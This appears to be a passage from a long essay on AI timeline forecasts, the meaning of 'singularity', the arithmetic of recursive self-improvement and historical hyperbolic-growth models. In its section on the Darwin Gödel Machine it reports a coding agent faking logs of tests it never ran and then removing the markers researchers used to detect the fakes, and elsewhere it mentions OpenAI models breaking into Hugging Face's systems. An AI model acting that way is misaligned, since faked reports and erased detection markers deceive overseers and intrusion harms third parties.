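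Patel gave his earlier estimate on the Limitless Podcast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he says that early that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but three months of evidence changed his mind. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the heaviest-using tenth of researchers increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day in a single summer.

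AI's ability in mathematics impressed Patel most. AI is much better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new theories, which is a serious limitation for mathematicians because they want to understand the subject. But an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works. Patel therefore thinks that the skills AI has shown in mathematics are more useful in AI research than in mathematics, and that AI could soon match the best human AI researchers.

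In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still argues that models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive, and he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can simply take over all office work. But he no longer expects this weakness to delay the automation of AI research for long.

Erdil used to be one of the best-known advocates of long timelines. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast with Barnett, he said his estimate of how long AI would take to automate remote work had fallen from 40 years to 30, mainly because AI companies' revenue was growing faster than he had expected. He gave much less weight to mathematics, which few people are paid to do. He wanted to see agents that could plan, adapt and use common sense, and noted that Claude had needed about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game.

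Erdil also had a theoretical reason. People differ so much at chess that it took about 100,000 times more computing power and software progress to take a program from club player to world champion. Evolution has probably refined the abilities that nearly everyone shares, such as using a fork, so he expected those to be the hardest for machines to match. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, from the same year, he and Tamay Besiroglu added that the Industrial Revolution needed simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance, as well as more powerful engines, and that very capable AI would likewise be only one part of an economic transformation.

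By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, expects that in 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If "full automation" includes physical work, it is harder than the remote work he was asked about in 2025, so his views have moved by more than the 15 years between the two dates.

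He had also raised his estimates of what AI companies would earn, which was his preferred evidence. In 2023, he thought leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year within a decade. By 2025, he found it plausible that OpenAI alone would reach $100 billion a year by 2029. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that rate by July 2026.

Barnett's forecasts show how much a date can depend on the event being forecast. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he moved his median for transformative AI to about 2047, partly because he now expected regulation to delay it by 3 to 10 years instead of 20. In the 2025 podcast, he expected sufficiently capable AI in 10 to 15 years, or about 2035 to 2040. But his median for the economy growing by 30% a year was 2045 or slightly later, because he was only 70–80% sure that even a cheap AI as good as people at everything would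 cause that growth.

### What a large revision shows

A forecaster whose probabilities are accurate should rarely have to raise them a lot. Suppose 100 forecasts each give an event a 10% chance, and they are right on average, so ten of the events happen. If 30 of those forecasts later rose to 60% and were still right on average, 18 events would happen instead of ten. At most 16 of the forecasts can rise that far. In general, an accurate probability p has at most a p/q chance of ever rising to q.

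A jump from 10% to 60% isn't proof of a bad forecast, but it should be rare. Many such jumps at once aren't strong evidence that each person had been wrong separately, because most of them were reacting to the same mathematical results and the same METR report on Anthropic. They also influence one another. Barnett wrote that he saw almost everyone else moving to earlier dates and tried to discount the bandwagon effect, but still decided to revise his forecast.

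Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks forecasters should have made many of November's revisions earlier, because AI companies had already described how fast they were moving. He seems right about at least some of the evidence. The figures on Claude's share of research and on OpenAI's spending were public in September, and revenue growth was visible well before that. Forecasters who suddenly revised their estimates in response to this evidence had been using outdated ones.

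In the podcast, Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way". If every revision makes the date earlier, the next one probably will too, so the forecaster should adopt the earlier date now. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised often enough to be sure there was a bias. That was reasonable in 2025, but it is harder to defend now that the date has moved another 15 years earlier. Without news, a median date should move later, because each year that passes without the event rules out the earliest possibilities.

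The argument doesn't establish how far forecasts should move, though, and opinion hasn't always shifted in the same direction. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, researchers gave later dates for 15 in its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are now revising too quickly. METR's report concerned AI's effect on AI research, but people with long timelines had mostly doubted that an AI that excels at AI research would soon lead to one that excels at everything. They expected a shortage of data from other fields to be an obstacle, and the report contains no evidence about that.

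Tadepalli's objection applies to the most dramatic new dates, including the 2027 forecasts from Lifland and colleagues, and to the second half of Patel's argument. Patel has good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence that this will produce the best expert in every field by 2030, a view he has held for only a few months. Erdil's forecast allows for both possibilities, with a 10–20% chance that AI will set off runaway improvement in its own software within three years and a median of 2040 for full automation.

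## The argument from human-level AI to a singularity

Even if AI becomes excellent at AI research next year, a singularity would follow only if better research led to better AI, which led to still better research, quickly enough and for long enough that past experience stopped being a useful guide. People who expect this disagree about how fast the loop would run, and they use "singularity" to mean different things.

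### Three meanings of the word

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity, each with a modest claim and a strong one.

| Meaning | Modest claim | Strong claim | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past did | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when a technology will arrive | Kurzweil |
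| Limit to prediction | Minds smarter than ours will make the future much stranger than new gadgets would | Nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can build minds that are smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits stop the process | Good |

The modest claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong ones conflict. Someone who extends a hardware trend to 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human minds won't speed it up, which contradicts the claim of an intelligence explosion. They also assume that we can foresee what such minds will do, which contradicts the claim that prediction has a limit.

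That limit is less absolute than it sounds, because we could foresee many of a superior mind's results without being able to foresee its methods. In Yudkowsky's illustration, you have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. But a beginner who has no idea where it will move can still predict that it will win.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats an intelligence explosion as the core meaning of "singularity". He distinguishes this from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, and accepts that the known laws of physics rule out the strict kind.

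### Are we in it?

In July 2026, Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", which could have any of these meanings. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interpreted the remark as a claim that AI can now improve itself.

A year earlier, Altman had written in *The Gentle Singularity* that we were "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started", but that daily life would change gradually. Scientists were using AI to do AI research faster, which he called a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better versions of itself. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that Altman said in a podcast interview on December 6, 2026, that we are "on the eve of the singularity".

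The earliest and latest of these statements are consistent, because an astronaut falling into a large black hole would cross its event horizon without noticing anything and still have the singularity ahead of her. The July statement does not fit, because nobody can be in the singularity in July and on the eve of it in December.

If the singularity is accelerating change, the July remark is true but uninformative. AI progress has sped up by several measures, such as METR's time horizons, but acceleration doesn't need a starting date. On a curve that doubles every year, the coming year always brings twice as much growth as the last one. Altman himself wrote in 2025 that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". If he was right, no point on the curve justifies saying "This is the moment", as he also did in July.

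The remark is partly true if the singularity is a limit to prediction. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that AI researchers' forecast for solving a famous mathematical problem was 28 years too late, and that Altman said in December he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029. Yet in the same interview he predicted that AI would end the common cold. He also wanted governments to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". That proposal makes sense only if people can still make such predictions.

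If the singularity is an intelligence explosion, the remark was premature. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted in August that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement (RSI), since people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing. In December Altman was still discussing whether to "push the button on full RSI". AI already helps to build better AI, but people do essential parts of the work.

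### Frozen networks and missing ladders

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney replied to Altman within days in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026). They take the term "singularity" from Vinge and say it requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and to improve itself repeatedly.

They argue that language models can't do the second because their parameters are fixed once training ends. They point out that the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterward and had learned nothing from what it did.

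In Good's argument, an intelligence explosion comes from machines designing better machines, which doesn't require any machine to change itself. A model's parameters are fixed in ordinary use, but it can still help train a better successor, just as a teacher can help students surpass her.

AI can also improve the software around a model without changing the model. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the researcher Jeff Clune. The agent read the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposed one change to its own code, made the change and tried the benchmark again. It archived earlier versions so that it could branch off from any of them. After 80 generations, its score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, and many of its changes also helped when the researchers swapped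 in a different language model.

The same experiment shows one way such loops can go wrong. The agent sometimes faked the logs of tests it hadn't run. When the researchers rewarded it for faking fewer logs, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the fakes. Such a loop improves whatever its score measures, so the score must keep measuring the right thing as the system gets better at finding loopholes.

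Riemer and Peter are more convincing when they say that every such improvement is still part of a process that people start. But a person could start a process that then runs for two years. The speed of the loop depends on how much of the work in each cycle has to wait for a human.

They also argue that it makes no sense to ask whether humans or machines are more intelligent, because AI vastly exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. They may be right, and that would be a good reason to distrust any single number for intelligence. But the loop in which AI designs better AI requires only skill at AI research, so a system with that skill would speed up the research even if it failed at many everyday tasks.

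Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a different objection from Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, who expects a singularity to involve AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The models in the Hugging Face incident were pursuing a task that people had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut them down. These differences matter a great deal for safety, but an intelligence explosion could happen while AI faithfully pursues a company's goal of building a better model.

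### Good's argument and what it leaves out

Good reasoned that a machine far better than people at everything intellectual could also design better machines, and he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Even if every machine can design a better one, an intelligence explosion happens only if the improvements stay large and come quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better than itself, and the gains keep halving. Every machine surpasses its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

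Chalmers makes these requirements explicit by dividing the argument into three premises:

- Equivalence: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- Extension: soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- Amplification: soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which he defines as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

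Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, and he allows centuries for the equivalence premise. So his argument could be sound even if nothing dramatic happens until 2200, and it can't support a claim that the singularity is happening this year.

Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a decision to prevent it. Two of the people best placed to run the self-improvement loop are now discussing such a decision. Dario Amodei has delayed a training run, and Altman, though he calls himself a natural-born accelerationist, wants AI companies to agree on common limits to self-improvement.

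Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would be an AI. In 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. The simulation argument matters less now that language models have come so far by another route. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and the singularity's most thorough critic, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence and disputes what is supposed to happen next.

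Chalmers bases the extension premise on the idea that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend. Parents can produce a human-level mind, but they can't produce a better one by trying twice as hard. Engineers who train a network can use more compute, more data or a better algorithm. The idea has held up well in mathematics and programming. But because AI's abilities are so uneven, the extension may happen one skill at a time, and AI could pass the human level in AI research years before it does in management.

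The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that a given increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The example with shrinking improvements violates this thesis. Thorstad mostly questions whether anyone has good reason to believe the thesis.

### How much evidence is enough?

Thorstad first argues that most things don't grow at an accelerating rate for long, so anyone who claims that intelligence will do so through several factors of ten needs extraordinary evidence. Steady exponential growth may be too slow to count as an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty.

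Many advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18, so almost all the growth comes in the last few weeks. Thorstad notes that in a 1960 model of this kind, world population became infinite in 2026.

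Thorstad's demand for strong evidence was reasonable in 2024, when nobody had measured a feedback loop at an AI company. METR has since estimated that AI caused most of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic. This makes it much more plausible that the loop can start, but it is far weaker evidence for the claim Thorstad finds extraordinary, that the loop would keep accelerating for ten or twenty doublings.

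He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved less than one. If AI research is like this, each improvement will make the next one harder, and the loop may slow to a stop.

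But each improvement also gives the researchers better tools, or adds more researchers. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger, and simple arithmetic shows that a small advantage can make a large difference.

### The loop in numbers

Suppose that AI's ability to do research takes 12 months to double, and that each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The second takes 9.6 months, the third about 7.7, and the total is

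12 + 12 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.8² + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the last, as in many runs of the *AI 2027* simulation, they fit into 12 ÷ 0.1 = 120 months. If every doubling takes 12 months, the total time has no limit, and growth is steadily exponential rather than explosive. The table also includes a case in which each doubling takes 1.1 times as long as the last because good ideas are running out.

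| Ability reached | Factor of 0.8 | Factor of 0.9 | Factor of 1 | Factor of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 40 months | 49 months | 60 months | 73 months |
| About 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 54 months | 78 months | 120 months | 191 months |
| About a million times (20 doublings) | 59 months | 105 months | 240 months | 687 months |
| Unlimited | 60 months | 120 months | Never | Never |

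Nothing physical doubles forever, so the bottom row can't come true, but comparing the rows shows how the fastest case's lead over steady growth increases. After five doublings, the lead is less than two years, and an observer with noisy data might struggle to tell the two cases apart. After twenty, it is fifteen years.

Steady growth that produced a millionfold increase in twenty years would transform the world even without an intelligence explosion, so someone can reject the feedback loop and still expect enormous change.

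Chalmers describes an older version of the loop that depends on speed alone. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of designers' work, and human-level AI takes over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The AI designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into four years. The argument assumes that making faster chips requires only thinking, but it also requires building factories.

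### Returns to research effort

Software is a better candidate for a fast loop because a company can run a better algorithm on the chips it already owns. Economists and forecasters describe this loop with one number, r, called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Software is twice as efficient if it does the same work with half the compute.

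Imagine a company that has put 1,000 researcher-years into its software. It hands all further research to AI, and its stock of chips never grows. After another 1,000 researcher-years, cumulative effort has doubled. The next doubling of effort will take 2,000 researcher-years. How long that takes depends on how many AI researchers the same chips can now run:

- If r is 1, the software has become twice as efficient, so the chips run twice as many AI researchers. Twice the work with twice the workforce takes the same time as before.
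- If r is 2, the software has doubled in efficiency twice, so the workforce is four times as big and does the work in half the time.
- If r is 0.5, the workforce has grown only 1.4 times, so the work takes 1.4 times as long.

So research accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. If S is efficiency and E is cumulative effort, S is proportional to Eʳ. When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S, so each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. This factor is 0.89 when r is 1.2, close to the factor in the table's 120-month case, and 0.79 when r is 1.5, close to the factor in the 60-month case.

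The calculation already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. At an r of 1.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.6 times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to do it.

This weakens one of Thorstad's main examples. He cites economists' research on Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, so the industry needed about 18 times as much research to keep up the same pace. About four doublings of research effort therefore produced more than twenty doublings of chip performance. The equivalent of r is about 5, so research can get much harder while r stays well above 1. Chips couldn't have set off an explosion by themselves, though, since each generation also needed new factories and a great deal of capital.

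### What is r for AI?

Nobody has measured r directly for frontier AI software, because companies rarely publish how much research went into each gain. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software with better records. They got roughly 1.4 for computer vision, which would mean accelerating progress, and roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which would not. These estimates are very uncertain, and none of the software is a language model.

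Readers have also argued about how later work quotes the figures. One commenter on *rebooting the singularity* thought a paper had cited some of them incorrectly, including a value of 1.51 for linear programming.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that the feedback loop could well overcome diminishing returns. Davidson has separately estimated r at about 1.2, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6.

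That range is too wide to settle the matter. If the first doubling takes a year, an r of 3.6 allows unlimited doublings within about two and a half years. At 1.2, they take about nine years. At 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and progress soon becomes very slow. A best guess slightly above 1 makes an explosion a serious possibility, but if the true value is modestly lower, progress would slow down instead.

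The value of r can also change. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall below 1. The explosion would be much larger if this happened after fifteen doublings than after three.

The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do a tenth of it at their usual speed, research can go at most ten times as fast as before, however good the AI becomes. Automating the last tenth therefore matters much more to the argument than going from half to nine-tenths.

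### More research or more intelligence?

Thorstad also objects that a big increase in computing power or efficiency doesn't produce a proportionate increase in intelligence. If AI's intelligence had doubled every two years along with its hardware, it would have grown 33 million times in fifty years, and Thorstad asks what that could even mean. According to *Summary*, an outline of his paper, he uses this objection against Bostrom, who assumed that intelligence had been doubling every 18 months. Thorstad replies that each improvement in hardware has raised intelligence less than the last, so raising it further has been getting harder.

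Bob McGrew's description of language models as "log linear" supports Thorstad, since it means each equal step in ability requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. The r model avoids this problem because it measures the amount of research instead of intelligence. If software becomes a thousand times more efficient, a company can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, even if none of them is any smarter.

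But more researchers don't always mean better research. Another commenter under *rebooting the singularity* asked whether five copies of ChatGPT would have ideas five times as good as one copy's. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. If the hardest problems in AI research are like chess in this respect, research would not speed up in proportion to the number of copies.

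Companies can use extra efficiency to train a more capable model instead. Chess gives a rough idea of how much they would need. The 100,000-fold gap that Erdil found between a club player and a world champion is nearly 17 doublings. If every doubling takes a year, closing that gap would take more than 16 years. With the factor of 0.9 it would take just over eight, and with 0.8 just under five.

Thorstad's objection doesn't stop the loop, but it lowers expectations of the result. Several years of accelerating progress might turn a good researcher into a brilliant one. The amplification premise, as Chalmers states it, requires a mind as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, and the arithmetic doesn't imply that.

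### Scarce chips

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a thousand times as many researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input (here, researchers) can replace another (compute).

A common formula for research output is

output = (½Cᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − p).

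C is the compute for experiments and L is the research labor, both set to 1 at the start. Keeping C at 1 and increasing L gives these results:

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is 0.5, even infinite labor would only double output, because researchers would run out of chips for their experiments, and the loop would stall almost immediately. With an elasticity of 2, researchers can largely make up for the shortage of chips by thinking harder.

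In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their simpler model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would mean that scarce compute hardly matters. Their other model accounted for frontier experiments getting bigger as the best models do, so that the same chips can run fewer of them each year. It gave an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

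With only four companies and ten years of data, neither result deserves much confidence. But the disagreement is informative because it depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to test ideas at nearly full scale. If small experiments are enough, better software reduces the computing power each one needs, and the loop can continue on fixed hardware.

Eth and Davidson don't think fixed compute would prevent an explosion. They also consider the months it takes to train each new model, which could set a minimum length for each cycle. They expect this to slow the loop without stopping it, since more efficient software also shortens training. A company would lose that advantage if it used every gain to train a bigger model.

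### Choosing the right experiment

Researchers who choose experiments well need fewer of them, which helps when chips are scarce. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The system under test designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the system then drew the conclusions, so differences in programming ability couldn't affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts.

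Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task. This comparison is demanding because the best attempts may come from different experts. AI systems' efficiency on the test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is like having 2.3 times as many chips for the experiments it covers. It makes the compute bottleneck less severe than a count of chips suggests, and the gain could feed back into the loop. But the gain is limited, because better taste can't reduce the number of experiments needed to settle a question below one, and that one may be very large.

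TasteVal also starts after somebody has chosen the problem. In a laboratory, people decide which questions are worth a month of computing, notice when a line of research has stopped producing results, and judge whether a gain on a small model will hold in a large one. The models' failure to design useful tests for METR in November suggests that they still have little of this judgment.

Some well-funded researchers are working on automating the rest. Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and several colleagues left the company in August to start Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first, as Axios reports. Their decision suggests that some well-informed people consider this possible, though founders tend to be optimists.

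### Outside the laboratory

Even a complete loop would at first speed up only AI research. A singularity in the everyday sense would also require the new AI to change medicine, industry and government at a similar pace. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that it will. Debating Daniel Kokotajlo in Limitless' *AI DEBATE*, he argued that AI is powerful but controllable, and will reshape society slowly.

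Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed the view in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in how people and organizations work than on AI's capabilities. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

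Faster thinking can't make a year-long drug trial take a week. In September, for example, Insilico Medicine gave a lung disease drug it had created with generative AI to the first patient in a new trial. According to Sanders, the trial will involve 320 patients over 52 weeks. If a drug needs three years of laboratory research and seven years of trials and approvals, an AI that does the laboratory research instantly still leaves a seven-year wait, so the whole process becomes only about 1.4 times as fast.

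Regulators could shorten some of that wait, and AI might eventually predict a drug's effects well enough to replace some trials, but those changes depend on rules and trust as much as on technology. Axios makes the same point about companies that have to redesign their work and employees who have to decide when to rely on a system that keeps changing.

The argument is strongest for fields that involve physical experiments, legal duties or public accountability. It is weaker for software, where a company can adopt a new model within days. AI companies are institutions too, and this year Anthropic has handed research over to Claude fast enough to keep the loop going.

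Slow institutions also don't protect anyone from people or AI systems that ignore them. Hugging Face didn't have to adopt OpenAI's models for those models to break into its systems. Benefits such as new drugs usually need approval, money and cooperation, while an attack needs only one weakness. If AI research accelerates sharply but everything else doesn't, the dangers could therefore arrive well before most of the benefits. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks, and strengthening it makes sense whether or not the loop leads to an explosion.

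## Whether the date of a singularity can be estimated

One published date for a singularity has just passed. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, calculated in *Science* that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that they picked the exact day as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. But the year came from a serious statistical fit, with a stated error of five and a half years either way, and the formula worked well for three decades.

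### A formula that worked until 1993

The team collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a bigger population should be better at keeping itself alive and should therefore grow at a faster rate. The curve that best matched the estimates was

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the divisor approaches zero and the population approaches infinity. The time the population takes to double is always roughly half the time left. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts it at 30 years in 1960, five years in 2016 and six months at the end of 2025.

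The formula typically came within about 7% of the historical estimates. The table compares it with what happened next.

| Year | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, but population growth was already too slow by 1980. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula required 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% by 1980 and 14% by 2020. The population had risen above the formula's prediction in the 1960s, so it took more than a decade after 1980 to fall below it.

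The fit was good because, for most of history, better technology meant that more children survived. Then people in one country after another chose to have smaller families. None of the 24 estimates could have shown this change, because it hadn't yet affected the world total.

Von Foerster's team also pointed out that the predicted date had been getting more precise. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, while they could predict it to within about ten. The precision improved because there was more data to fit the curve, which doesn't show that growth will keep following it.

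Von Foerster didn't believe that the population would become infinite, as Time reported in 1960. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that he expected society to find a way to limit its growth. On that reading he was right, although he thought limiting growth would be extraordinarily difficult, and it happened without any worldwide plan.

### Other curves and other dates

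This is hyperbolic growth, and people have fitted similar curves to several other records. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) plots 1 divided by the population, which falls in a straight line when growth is hyperbolic and reaches zero at the singularity. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) does something similar for the world's total economic output. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, combine population with economic and financial data, and Roodman uses economic output since 10,000 BCE.

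| Data | Years covered | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 to the 1950s | 2026, give or take 5.5 years |
| Population | 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |
| Economic output | 1 to 1973 | July 23, 2005 |
| Population, economic and financial data | Most of known history | 2052, give or take 10 years |
| Economic output | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047, give or take 16 years |

The curve for economic output up to 1973 fits the data almost perfectly, but the singularity date it gives passed more than twenty years ago. A close fit is therefore poor evidence for a date, even when the data cover two thousand years.

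Roodman's model is the most careful of these. In his essay, he uses a small example to explain why an economy might grow hyperbolically. He imagines an economy that has one unit each of labor, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labor, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. People can then invest four times as much as before, so in the next generation all four inputs triple. Output rises to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold the generation before.

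Roodman also allowed for the randomness of history, such as plagues and lucky inventions, by running the model thousands of times. When the model starts from 10,000 BCE, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 1527. When it starts from actual output in 2019, the median year is 2047, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

Nobody should be as sure of anything about the economy as this figure implies. It is so extreme because it assumes that the model has the right structure, which is the assumption that failed for von Foerster. That assumption already looks doubtful here, because growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The model gives an even chance that the world economy, which now grows by about 3% a year, will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth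 rate* (Roodman 2026) still gives a median of 2047.

Roodman, like Johansen and Sornette, treats the infinity as a sign that some change of regime is coming, not as a forecast of infinite output, because the formula must stop working before it gets there. All five dates can sensibly be read this way, as deadlines by which the old pattern must have broken. The break can come long before the deadline, as it did when population growth began to slow 58 years before von Foerster's date.

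The pattern could also return. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that in the old loop, more people produced more technology, which supported more people, and that the loop stalled when richer societies stopped having more children. AI could restart it by letting a company turn money directly into researchers, and AI companies may now be starting to do this. That is a good reason to take the historical curves seriously. But if the loop runs through AI, the useful evidence about its speed comes from AI laboratories, and population figures from the Roman Empire add very little.

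### Looking for symptoms

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus worked out how an approaching singularity would show up in ordinary economic statistics and then looked for those signs, rather than extending one curve. He defined the singularity as the point when the economy grows by more than 20% a year.

In his model, companies produce things with labor and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. If companies can easily replace labor with information capital, they use more and more of it. Since the economy also produces the information capital, growth leads to more of it, which leads to more growth. If they can't replace labor easily, labor becomes the bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering. In one simulation, with fairly easy replacement and computers that improve by 10% a year, growth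 becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

Nordhaus ran six tests on American data, most of which ended in 2014 or 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labor | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | No |
| Owners of capital get a rising share of income | Yes, but about a century away |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
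| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but more than a century away |
| Official statistics are hiding fast productivity growth | No |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His estimate of a century assumes that capital's share of income keeps rising at a constant rate. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when that share reaches about 80%. The share was around 40% and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would reach 80% in about 2100.

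A straight line is an odd choice for a process that accelerates in Nordhaus's own model. The early stages of a runaway would look like a slow, steady rise, so the line would give a date that is much too late. His tests also respond late, because a new technology affects national statistics only after thousands of companies have adopted it. Their results would have been the same even if somebody had built a human-level machine in a laboratory in 2014. The tests are still very useful because anyone can repeat them each year, and because Nordhaus stated in advance what would count as evidence against him.

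Roodman and Nordhaus both used economic data, but their dates are half a century apart, mostly because they chose different periods. Roodman used twelve thousand years of history, which include the farming and industrial revolutions, so the trend accelerates. Nordhaus used the decades since 1950, which show no such acceleration because they include a long slowdown in productivity.

### Predictions that came too early

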